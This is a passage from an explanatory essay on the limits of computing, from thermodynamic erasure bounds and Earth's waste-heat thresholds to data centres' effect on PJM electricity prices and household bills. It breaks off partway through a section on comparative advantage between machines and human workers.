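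Space is full of faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 K, which cools as the universe expands. The accelerating expansion also sets a permanent minimum of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K on the temperature of space, and the radiation will fall below that after 1.4 trillion years. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule used then would erase about 10^30 times as many bits as one used now. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would erase more bits then than the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

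Reversible computing does not remove the reason to wait for the universe to cool, because memory slowly accumulates errors and correcting them requires erasure. But there are good reasons not to wait for the lowest temperature. Below 10^-8 K, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would also need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. At 10^-8 K, it could perform around 10^93 erasures in total.

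The hypothesis also requires civilisations that arose long before humanity, can control large regions of space, agree internally to wait, and leave few visible traces while waiting.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept the Landauer limit but reject the hypothesis's conclusion. They argue that a civilisation can transfer its entropy to any matter that is not yet as disordered as its energy allows, so it does not have to send that entropy into space. This unused capacity for disorder, which they call negentropy, is in effect blank memory, and the universe already contains an enormous amount of it. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

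Two kilograms of water illustrate the point. Suppose one is at 360 K and the other at 300 K. An ideal engine running between them could power erasures and put the entropy into the cooler water until both reached 330 K. If C is the heat capacity of each kilogram, 4,186 joules per kelvin, the number of bits erased is

C ln(330² / (360 × 300)) / (k ln 2) ≈ 3.6 × 10^24

The temperature of space does not appear in the formula. No energy has left the water either, so the civilisation can still use its remaining warmth when space is colder. The universe has many hot stars and cold planets, and a civilisation could use the temperature differences between them now without giving up the later benefit.

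Waiting does help once everything within reach is at the same temperature. The only difference left is then between that matter and space. For matter r times as hot as space, the number of erasures is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r

If r is 100, this is about 94. If space then becomes a thousand times colder, it is almost 100,000, so waiting allows over a thousand times as many erasures. A civilisation that used each small fall in temperature as it came would gain almost nothing after its first round. Even so, Bennett and colleagues suggest that the civilisation could avoid waiting by trapping some background radiation in an insulated container and putting its own entropy there. It would have to wait only when it had no more matter from which to build containers.

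The reply refutes the claim that computing now must waste resources. It relies on the second law of thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly. Sandberg also accepts in his paper that a computer can erase bits by using up the order in a reservoir instead of energy.

However, the reply succeeds only for a civilisation with nearly perfect engines and insulation. A civilisation that let its waste heat escape into space, as every computer does today, would lose that energy for good, and Sandberg's comparison between using energy early and using it late would still hold. The reply also doesn't show that late computing is unimportant, since most of the possible erasures could still lie in the far future.

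The dispute has a clearer implication for the Fermi paradox. On Bennett and colleagues' account, stars shining freely into space are a waste, and a civilisation should bring as much matter as possible under its control and keep it from mixing with the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues had already answered that an average star loses only about 0.07% of its mass by shining, so a civilisation that could turn mass into energy might ignore the loss. Such a civilisation could still stay quiet, but it would no longer have a thermodynamic reason to do so. Bennett and colleagues also warn that both arguments use a simple model of the background radiation and might fail in a more realistic one.

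### Energy held and energy spent

Other physical limits apply even to a computer that never erases anything. The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out in 2000 how fast one kilogram of matter could compute and how much it could store. His speed limit uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, give as a maximum number of operations per second for a system with energy E:

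2E / (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Lloyd's memory limit is the largest entropy that the same energy could have in a given volume, divided by k ln 2. If the kilogram became radiation filling one litre, it could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvins. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) describes a related rule, the Bekenstein bound, which limits the memory in any region of space with a given amount of energy.

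These limits concern energy that the computer holds. In quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can change faster from one distinct state to another, but the change does not use up the energy. A joule held in a computer would allow up to 6 × 10^33 operations every second for as long as it stayed there, whereas a joule used to erase bits at room temperature is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures in total.

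A real machine would face both limits, because it would make errors. Suppose Lloyd's one-kilogram computer made one error in every billion operations and erased each error at the computer's own temperature. It would give off about eight times as much heat per second as the Sun and would run out of energy in 30 trillionths of a second.

Krauss and Starkman calculate how many bits a civilisation could process with all the energy it could ever collect. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and energy sent back from them weakens on the way as space expands. A civilisation that started now could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is 1/64 of the energy within the universe's horizon in their simplest model. At the lowest temperature that space will ever reach, this would be enough for 1.35 × 10^120 bits. They conclude that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, can last no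 more than 600 years.

Starting from a single bit, reaching that figure would take about 400 doublings of 18 months each, so growth from today's level would have to stop sooner. The total is best supported as a limit on the number of bits erased. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing any bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, but Bennett's reversible computer needs that energy only for the bits it erases.

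## How much computing Earth's sunlight and climate allow

The limits on computing confined to one planet are much lower than those set by physics as a whole. Earth intercepts sunlight carrying about 8,600 times as much energy as people now use. Computers powered by nuclear fusion, or by any other source that adds new heat, would warm the planet dangerously at a much lower level, roughly 250 times today's energy use.

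### Growth at 15% a year

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon rising energy demand would run into physical limits. They start from the world's present demand of 633 exajoules (EJ) a year. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, so this is an average of 20 terawatts. If demand grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it is

D = 633 × e^(rt)

The time until demand reaches a limit M is therefore

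t = ln(M / 633) / r

The sunlight that Earth intercepts carries 5.47 million EJ a year, or 8,650 times present demand. The natural logarithm of 8,650 is 9.07, so demand growing continuously at 15% a year would reach this limit in about 60 years. At 3% a year, close to the recent growth of electricity use, it would take about 300 years.

Heat sets another limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can radiate more heat into space only by becoming hotter. Nachtrieb and Smith work out how much energy people would have to use each year to bring the planet to the boiling point of water:

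D = P × [(373 / T)⁴ − 1]

Earth absorbs 3.83 million EJ of sunlight a year, after clouds, ice and land reflect 30% of what arrives. Heat from human energy use adds to this and raises Earth's temperature. In one estimate, if human energy use grew 15% a year, the added heat would make Earth hot enough to boil water in 67 years.

That figure mixes two temperatures. Their equations make T about 255 kelvins, which is Earth's effective temperature, the temperature at which a body with no atmosphere would radiate as much heat as Earth does. But the oceans boil at the surface, which averages 288 kelvins because greenhouse gases trap heat. If the formula uses 288 kelvins, boiling takes half as much energy and arrives after 62 years. The correction is small because, at this growth rate, halving the limit brings the date forward by less than five years.

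The paper also considers fusion reactors fuelled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. At 15% growth, the oceans' deuterium would last 147 years, but the planet would boil long before the fuel ran out, so a civilisation that runs on fusion would be limited by its ability to get rid of heat.

Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if energy production or computing moved into space, and the paper calls collecting solar power there "the obvious next step". Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the company's interest is mainly a reason for caution about the assumptions, especially the growth rate.

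### Starting from data centres

The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, and the 60-year result applies it to all the energy people use. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. That is 1.5 EJ, or less than a quarter of one percent of the 633 EJ in the formula. Starting from 1.5 EJ, the time to reach the sunlight limit is

ln(5,470,000 / 1.5) / 0.15 ≈ 101 years

Counting the fuel that power plants burned to make the electricity would shorten this by about seven years.

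In the paper's own simulation, solar panels cover Earth's surface around 2100, rather than in 2084 as the 60-year figure implies. The simulation assumes that AI's demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but at the growth rates they cite this would happen in the late 2050s.

### When waste heat becomes dangerous

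People would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula that works for smaller rises in temperature. With their figures for Earth, it is

ΔT / T = (1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1

Q is the waste heat released per square metre of Earth's surface, in watts, and 238 is the sunlight absorbed per square metre. A 1% rise in Earth's effective temperature therefore takes

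Q = 238 × (1.01⁴ − 1) ≈ 9.7 watts per square metre

Over the whole planet, this is 4,900 terawatts, or 156,000 EJ a year, about 246 times present energy use. One percent would warm the surface by almost 3°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

The table gives the number of years until energy use reaches this threshold and several higher ones. The temperature rows assume that all the energy comes from sources that add new heat.

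| Threshold | Energy per year | All energy, 3% growth | All energy, 15% growth | Data centres alone, 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% warmer (about 3°C) | 156,000 EJ | 183 | 37 | 77 |
| 2% warmer (about 6°C) | 316,000 EJ | 207 | 41 | 82 |
| 15% warmer (about 42°C) | 2.9 million EJ | 281 | 56 | 96 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 5.5 million EJ | 302 | 60 | 101 |
| Surface at 100°C | 7.0 million EJ | 310 | 62 | 102 |

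Balbi and Lingam chose the 2% threshold because ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 15%, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space.

This simple formula agrees fairly well with detailed climate models. One study projected waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. At that level, the formula gives 0.36°C of warming, while the study's simulations gave 0.44°C to 0.54°C. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would amplify the warming, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat lower.

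Waste heat is a minor problem today. Heat from all human energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Data centres contribute about 0.0001 watts per square metre. For now, the carbon dioxide from the power plants that supply them affects the climate far more than the servers' heat.

Confusing waste heat with greenhouse warming can produce alarming results. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn that Earth will pass a critical limit in 6.5 years. They estimate that the planet can absorb another 1.42 × 10^23 joules before it is 1.5°C warmer than in preindustrial times, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10^22 joules it now gains each year. They call that gain waste heat, but nearly all of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. All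 the energy people use equals 3% of the yearly gain, and the energy data centres use equals less than 0.01%, so the 6.5-year estimate would be the same without AI. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's direct heat is minor at present.

### Fusion, beamed power and dark panels

Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms or underground. Solar power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because most of that sunlight would have missed Earth. Computers in orbit would radiate their heat into space.

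Most of the heat from solar panels on the ground comes from sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. A square metre of desert might receive an average of 250 watts of sunlight. If the sand reflects 30%, it absorbs 175 watts. A dark panel that reflects only 5% absorbs 237.5 watts. It turns 50 watts of this into electricity, which becomes heat at the data centre, and the other 187.5 watts warm the panel and the air. The panel therefore adds 62.5 watts of heat to the planet while supplying 50 watts of electricity.

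Balbi and Lingam reach a much more favourable result for solar power. In their model, ground panels add at most 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power. But they assume that panels convert all the light they absorb, whereas real panels convert about a fifth of the light that falls on them. The next table compares several sources, assuming that a fusion plant converts 40% of its heat to electricity and a ground station converts 80% of a beam from orbit.

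| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion plant | 2.5 watts |
| Power beamed from orbit | 1.25 watts |
| 20% efficient panels on pale sand | 1.25 watts |
| 40% efficient panels on pale sand | 0.6 watts |
| 20% efficient panels on dark water that reflects 6% | 0.05 watts |

The solar figures are slightly too high, since clouds and air would have absorbed some of the light that the sand reflected. Even so, the heat that panels add depends heavily on the colour of the ground under them. Panels that reflected as much light as the ground would add no heat.

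Land would limit solar power before heat did. Panels on pale sand would have to cover about 79 million square kilometres, more than half of all land, to warm Earth by 1%. They would supply 3,900 terawatts of electricity, twice as much as fusion plants could deliver for the same warming.

By the same formula, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, because Earth would no longer reflect any sunlight. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) warn that capturing so much sunlight would have dramatic effects on the climate and living things. Matching Earth's sunlight with energy from other sources would warm the planet even more, by about 50°C according to their estimate and by more than 70°C according to the formula.

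A civilisation could offset its waste heat by making Earth absorb less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and shades in space. Blocking about 4% of sunlight would cancel the waste heat that causes a 1% rise in temperature. This would suit a planet powered by fusion better than one powered by solar panels, which would lose about 4% of their output.

### The Kardashev scale

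In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. A formula fills in the steps between them:

K = log₁₀(P / 10^6 watts) / 10

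Humanity uses 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives it a rating of 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Each increase of 0.1 takes ten times as much power. Type I, a rating of 1.0, begins at 10^16 watts. Using all the sunlight that Earth intercepts would give a rating of 1.12.

By this formula, a civilisation that reached Type I on Earth using fusion or another non-solar source would release enough waste heat to raise the planet's absolute temperature by 2%, or about 6°C.

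Growth at 15% a year would quickly carry humanity through the rest of the scale. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, demand equals the Sun's entire output after 204 years. After another 33 years, it equals the output of all the stars within 20 light years, and people would have to expand at the speed of light to keep up. No energy source could sustain 15% growth after that.

### The amount of computing within the heat limit

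Fusion plants could supply about 2,000 terawatts of electricity if Earth's temperature were allowed to rise by 1%, roughly 100,000 times the average power that AI used in 2025. If half of that electricity reached GPUs that matched the H100's rated efficiency, they could perform 1.4 × 10^27 operations a second, enough to train a leading language model 14 times every second.

If the energy efficiency of conventional chips improved 207-fold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the same power would allow about 3 × 10^29 operations a second, or 9 × 10^36 a year. After that, computing on Earth could grow only by adding heat, capturing more sunlight or switching to a different kind of chip.

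### Why Erdil and Besiroglu are less worried

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) doubt that fundamental physical limits will hold back economic growth this century. Their paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examines whether AI that can do most human work would lead to "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Physical limits are one of the objections they consider.

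They answer that people use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth, and that 10^40 operations a year seem physically possible on Earth alone. They estimate that simulating one human worker takes about 10^23 operations a year, so 10^40 would be enough for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive. Even if each worker used as much energy as a person does now, the workforce could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They conclude that physical limits are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth.

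The 0.01% figure is correct, although another passage in the paper gives figures that imply 0.1%. Performing 10^40 operations on 2,000 terawatts would leave 6 × 10^-18 joules for each operation. That is about 2,000 times the Landauer limit, so it is physically possible, but the chips would have to be over 100,000 times as efficient as an H100. Conventional chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency ceiling would fall short by a factor of about 1,000. A civilisation would probably need reversible chips to come close.

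Even without such chips, the 2,000 terawatts allowed by the heat limit would run about 440 billion of these virtual workers at the H100's efficiency, or more than 50 for every living person. At the highest efficiency conventional chips could reach, the same power would run about 90 trillion.

### What the two papers disagree about

The two papers agree on the physics. If people use 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth, their use can grow by a factor of nearly 10,000, which matches the room for growth that Nachtrieb and Smith find. The main difference is that Nachtrieb and Smith ask when exponential growth would have to end, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether physical limits would prevent very fast growth from happening at all.

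A period of explosive growth could easily fit within these limits and still end within a lifetime. If energy use rose in step with an economy growing at 30% a year, it would reach the 1% heat threshold in 21 years, when the economy would be 246 times as large as it is now, and the sunlight limit in 35. Erdil and Besiroglu can therefore be right that physics would not prevent explosive growth, even if growth that began in 2040 reached the heat threshold in the early 2060s. Their paper doesn't discuss the warming of the planet, which would limit such growth well before a shortage of sunlight did.

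They consider practical shortages a more likely obstacle than fundamental physics, rating it "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely" that land, energy or slow investment would block explosive growth. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand less than a hundredfold. They argue that this would be enough if the move to full automation took 20 years or less.

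The papers also treat energy demand differently. Nachtrieb and Smith take its growth rate as given, so better chips cannot delay the limit in their model. Erdil and Besiroglu allow output to rise without a matching rise in energy use. For example, if computing used all the energy and chips became 207 times as efficient, growth at 30% a year could continue for another 20 years before reaching the heat threshold.

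### Extending a trend for a century

The dates in both sets of calculations depend far more on the growth rate than on the size of the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% growth rate from the past five years, which are very weak evidence about growth over the next hundred. They also report that growth since 2015 has averaged 12.7%. At that rate, data centres would reach the sunlight limit in 119 years instead of 101. At 5%, they would take about 300 years.

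Earlier forecasts of this kind have assumed growth in energy use that was either too fast or too slow. The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that human heat would be comparable to the Sun's within two hundred years if energy use kept growing as it was then. That would have required growth of about 5% a year. Growth has averaged about 2% since the 1960s, and at that rate it would take more than 450 years from 1969. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year, half the actual rate.

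Nachtrieb and Smith list forces that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training text. Growth could also stop being exponential. If the world's energy use rose by a fixed 13.5 EJ each year, about 2% of today's total, it would take more than 11,000 years to reach the 1% heat threshold.

Growth in computing would probably become unaffordable before it overheated the planet. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024 cost about $25 billion, while world economic output was about $110 trillion. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year and the economy by 3%, their electricity bill would equal world output after 70 years. If hardware cost eleven times as much as electricity, as it does at AI sites today, the combined cost would equal world output after 49 years. Data centres would not reach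 the 1% heat threshold until year 77.

Cheaper hardware and power would postpone that point, but spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever. A century of 15% growth in data centres' energy use is therefore plausible only if the economy also grows far faster than it does today. Erdil and Besiroglu think such economic growth is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all human work.

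## Household electricity bills near data centres

Households in parts of the United States already compete with data centres for electricity, even though demand is far below any limit set by sunlight or waste heat. A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending mainly on whether the region has power plants and lines to spare and on how regulators divide the costs.

### How a data centre changes a bill

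Suppose a small utility serves 100,000 households. Each uses 10 MWh a year, close to the American average, and draws 3 kW at the busiest hour. Together they use 1 TWh a year and need 300 MW at the peak. A new data centre then adds a constant 100 MW, or 0.876 TWh a year.

A data centre can raise the wholesale price that utilities pay for electricity. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first and pay every plant the price of the most expensive one they need. If the most expensive plant normally costs $40 per megawatt-hour, and the data centre makes the operator start a $50 plant in a quarter of all hours, the average price rises by $2.50 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year then pays $25 more.

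Many grid operators also pay power plants to be available at peak demand in a future year. In a capacity auction, they accept the cheapest offers until they have enough, then pay every accepted plant the price of the last offer. Suppose households need 300 MW and the last offer is $20 per kilowatt. A data centre then adds 100 MW of demand, which raises the last offer to $80. The data centre pays $8 million for its own 100 MW. The households' cost rises from $6 million to $24 million, or by $180 each, although they use no more than before. A data centre can therefore pay the full price of everything it uses and still make other people's electricity more expensive.

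New lines can also add to the bill. Suppose the data centre needs a line and a substation that cost the utility $10 million a year. If the utility divides this cost among all customers in proportion to the electricity they use, the households pay 53% of it, or $53 each a year.

On the other hand, the existing network costs about the same to maintain however much electricity flows through it. If the data centre pays one cent per kilowatt-hour towards that cost, it contributes $8.76 million a year, and regulators can cut each household's annual bill by $88.

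| Change in a household's yearly bill | Region with spare plants and lines | Region short of both |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale energy | 0 | +$25 |
| Capacity | 0 | +$180 |
| New line | 0 | +$53 |
| Share of the existing network | −$88 | −$88 |
| Total | −$88 | +$170 |

The prices in this example are invented, but a fourfold jump in the cost of capacity is not extreme. The cost of the PJM region's yearly capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

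### Prices in growing states up to 2024

For years, most of the country seems to have been closer to the first column. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared how average prices changed in 48 states between 2019 and 2024, after inflation. Its statistical model allowed for seven other influences, including natural gas prices, rooftop solar panels and the cost of wildfires in California. When one state's electricity use grew by 10% more than another's, its price fell on average by 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour relative to the other's.

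That would save a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year about $60 annually, but the average price includes what offices and factories pay. When Wiser and colleagues looked at household prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that utilities have tended to divide costs in favour of large customers, who also accounted for most of the growth. The study is therefore good evidence that growth did not generally raise prices in those years, but weak evidence that it lowered household bills.

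Their explanation is the same as for the $88 saving in the example. Utilities were spending heavily to replace old lines and equipment, and growing states could spread that cost over more sales. Rooftop solar had the opposite effect. Where panels supplied an extra 5% of a state's electricity, prices rose by about 1.1 cents, although some homeowners buy panels because prices are already high.

Data centres accounted for only part of the growth the study measured. Ostrovsky notes that Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of the electricity, often had smaller price increases than the country overall between 2020 and 2025. This fits the study's result, but it cannot show what prices in those states would have been without data centres.

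### Checking the 76% rise

Conditions in the PJM region changed soon after the study's data ended. In June 2025, capacity began to cost customers more than transmission for the first time since 2019, according to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026) reports that total wholesale costs rose 56% that year, to $80.5 billion.

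Between January and March 2026, a megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the PJM region cost $136.53 on average. The same months of 2025 had averaged $77.78, so the price had risen by 76%. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) and Marshall's *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attribute the increase to demand from data centres. Ostrovsky, citing PJM's market monitor, says data centres contributed up to a quarter of the increase.

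The monitor's figures suggest that even a quarter is slightly high for those three months. Particle News' *PJM power prices jump 76% as AI data centers strain the grid* reports that capacity charges rose 398%. The monthly figures in the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put them at about $17.90 per megawatt-hour for the first quarter, so they must have been about $3.60 a year before. The $14.30 difference is 24% of the total increase, which is probably the source of the one-quarter figure. But the monitor attributes only part of the rise in capacity costs to data centres. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for $11.11 of the $19.61 cost of capacity. If the share was the same in the first quarter, data centres added about $10, or 17% of the total increase.

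Most of the rest came from energy itself. The average real-time price rose from $52.20 to $87.57. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* says the monitor attributed the rise mainly to fuel, overloaded lines and the market power of some generators. Winter Storm Fern in late January pushed the total cost of power that month to $191 per megawatt-hour, but it had fallen to $91 by April.

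The August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) covers the first seven months of the year, a longer period that reduces the effect of the storm.

| Dollars per megawatt-hour, January to July | 2025 | 2026 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 51.51 | 75.47 | 23.96 | 65% |
| Capacity | 8.11 | 19.34 | 11.23 | 30% |
| Transmission | 18.24 | 19.38 | 1.14 | 3% |
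| Other | 1.71 | 2.34 | 0.63 | 2% |
| Total | 79.57 | 116.53 | 36.96 | 100% |

The monitor estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the total 2026 price through the capacity auctions. That is 9% of the price and at most 28% of the increase, since data centres had already raised capacity costs in June and July of 2025. If utilities passed on the full amount, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more annually. Households that use much of their electricity at the peak would pay more than that.

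This estimate leaves out any effect data centres have on the price of energy or transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). It also covers all data centres, including those running before the AI boom, so part of the $10.48 is not due to recent growth.

When a line would carry too much power and no power plant can relieve it, PJM's software adds a penalty to the energy price, normally based on $2,000 per megawatt-hour. These penalties were the main cause of the rise in energy prices in the first half of 2026, accounting for 45% of it, while fuel accounted for 35%. The monitor says that PJM triggered most of the penalties on its largest lines by lowering the lines' limits in its software, typically by 5%, and that PJM was wrong to do so about 94% of the time. Data centres may still have contributed by adding load to the lines. On 26 May, lines in Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" exceeded their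 limits for several hours.

All of this is compatible with the findings of Wiser and colleagues. They studied retail prices in 48 states up to 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity, whereas the monitor studied wholesale costs in one region that was running short of capacity. Wiser and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity auctions have raised retail prices in that region since 2025, and cite a report that households in New Jersey faced increases of 20%. They think the duration of these increases depends on how soon companies can build affordable new supply.

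### Real demand or a bad forecast

PJM buys capacity at auction for a future year, so customers can pay for capacity to supply data centres that do not exist yet. Its forecast for the year starting June 2025 included 7.9 GW of data-centre demand, and its forecast for the year starting June 2028 includes 21.5 GW. Actual electricity use in the region grew by only 2.5% in the first half of 2026, while the cost of capacity tripled. Some industry observers therefore blame PJM's forecasts for the price increases.

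A wrong forecast could be expensive for the small utility's households. If the operator bought 400 MW of capacity, the data centre never opened, and the operator could not resell the surplus, the households would have to pay the data centre's $8 million as well. Their bills would then rise by $260 each instead of $180.

The monitor partly agrees with the critics. Its president, Joseph Bowring, said that three of the auctions were not competitive, "primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers". Both sides accept that demand expected from data centres raised the price of capacity, but they disagree about how many of those data centres will open. The 6.8 GW shortfall in July's auction does not show which side is right, because PJM measured it against its own forecast.

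Critics of the forecasts point to Texas, where the main grid operator, ERCOT, holds no capacity auctions. Power plants there earn money by selling energy, and regulators let the price rise very high when supply is short, so a data centre has little effect on prices until it starts to draw power. Texas has also attracted many data centres, but Ostrovsky reports that its prices rose much less than PJM's, roughly in line with the national average.

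The comparison is suggestive, but Texas differs from PJM in other ways. Works in Progress explains that new plants in Texas can connect before the utility has finished upgrading the grid, provided they cut their output when lines are full. Between December 2020 and September 2025, the state's peak solar output rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW, and companies have added 8.6 GW of batteries since 2020. This new supply could explain much of the difference in prices. In PJM, many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more for a connection. If 30% of them had been running, the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less.

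Forecasts also cannot explain the rise in PJM's energy prices, which accounts for about two thirds of the total. They probably made customers pay early for data centres, and slow connections probably made the price much higher than necessary.

Whichever side is right, the July 2026 auction will cost customers $16.4 billion in the year from June 2028. The monitor attributes $6.3 billion of this to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges, over the last four auctions. Particle News reports that PJM is extending its limit on capacity prices through 2029. This protects households from a further jump but also limits what new power plants can earn.

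### Separate tariffs and a separate auction

A tariff is the schedule of prices and terms on which a utility serves a group of customers. Many utilities now have separate tariffs for very large users. One in Virginia requires 14-year commitments from January 2027. In the example, a tariff could make the data centre pay for its own line, which would save each household $53. This works only if regulators can identify which equipment a data centre made necessary, which is difficult when a new line also serves several towns.

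A tariff does much less to reduce the $180 for capacity. Utilities across 13 states and the District of Columbia buy capacity from the same regional market, so data centres in Virginia can raise the price for a household in New Jersey, whatever tariff Virginia adopts.

The monitor proposes to take data centres out of the common auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one. The households in the example would then pay $20 per kilowatt again, and the data centre would pay the cost of its own supply. However, the rules would have to stop existing plants from leaving the household auction for the better-paying one. Even with a separate auction, new supply could not arrive before companies had built the plants.

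PJM (2026) presented the gas industry with a schedule that included a faster connection process by August for customers who bring their own new power plants. By the end of the year, PJM planned to be able to cut the electricity supply to data centres that bring none. This gives developers a strong reason to add supply, but it requires PJM to have the legal authority to treat new customers differently, and utilities have disputed that authority.

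### Companies' pledges

AI companies have pledged to pay for their own supply. How much this helps households depends on what the pledge covers. The data centre in the example already pays for its 100 MW of capacity, but households still pay $18 million more. To leave them no worse off, the company would have to refund that money or add 100 MW of new capacity before the data centre opened. Buying the output of an existing plant would not be enough, because other customers would lose that supply.

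The company could easily afford the refund. At the hardware cost used earlier for AI sites, 100 MW of computing equipment costs about $600 million a year, so an $18 million refund would add 3%. Agreeing on the amount is harder, because it depends on what the price would have been without the data centre. A pledge binds a company only if a contract or tariff includes it.

A data centre that generates its own power avoids most of the effect on capacity prices, but it can still affect household bills. If it runs gas turbines, it adds to demand for gas, and gas plants set much of the price of electricity in PJM.

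### Pauses in Texas and elsewhere

The most drastic response is to stop connecting data centres. In August 2026, Texas paused approvals of large new grid connections. Works in Progress had reported that data centres there were seeking 143.5 GW of connections by October 2025, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. ERCOT, the grid's operator, also expected to be short of power by the summer of 2028.

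A pause on new connections gives the operator time to find out which requests are genuine, but it needs a clear condition for ending, such as proof that developers have customers or that enough new power plants are ready. It does nothing about data centres that are already connected. It will keep future prices down only if companies keep building power plants in the meantime, and investors may be less willing to fund them if their largest potential customers have to wait.

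Texans also have less to gain on capacity, because they pay no separate charge for it, but they do pay for power lines. In one typical part of the state, the regulated share of an average household's bill, which includes grid costs, grew from 28% in 2002 to 40% in 2025. A pause could prevent spending on lines for data centres that never open, but it would also delay contributions from data centres that would have helped pay for the existing network.

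The incoming governor has also promised a pause on permits, and voters in several places approved restrictions on data centres in November. These local limits can keep out noise, pollution and new power lines. They are less effective at protecting bills in a shared market such as PJM's, where a town that refuses a data centre may still pay the higher capacity price if the developer builds it in a neighbouring state.

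## Human wages and food when machines bid for energy and land

A data centre that adds a hundred dollars to its neighbours' electricity bills is a minor problem for people with jobs. Competition for energy and land would be far more serious if machines did every job better than people, because most households would then have much less money to bid with. Whether people could still earn a living depends on what limits the number of machines. People could keep well-paid work if chips are scarce, but wages could fall below the price of food if energy or land is scarce.

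### Comparative advantage

The usual starting point is comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose a machine can make 100 engineering designs or give 20 haircuts in an hour, while a person can make one design or give two haircuts.

| | Designs per hour | Haircuts per hour | Designs given up per haircut |
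|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten times as many designs for each haircut as the person does. Suppose both work ten hours a day and customers want 20 haircuts. If the machine cuts the hair, that takes an hour, and it makes 900 designs in the other nine. If the person cuts it instead, the machine makes 1,000 designs. The person could have made only 10 designs in that day, so both sides gain from any wage between 10 and 100 designs a day.

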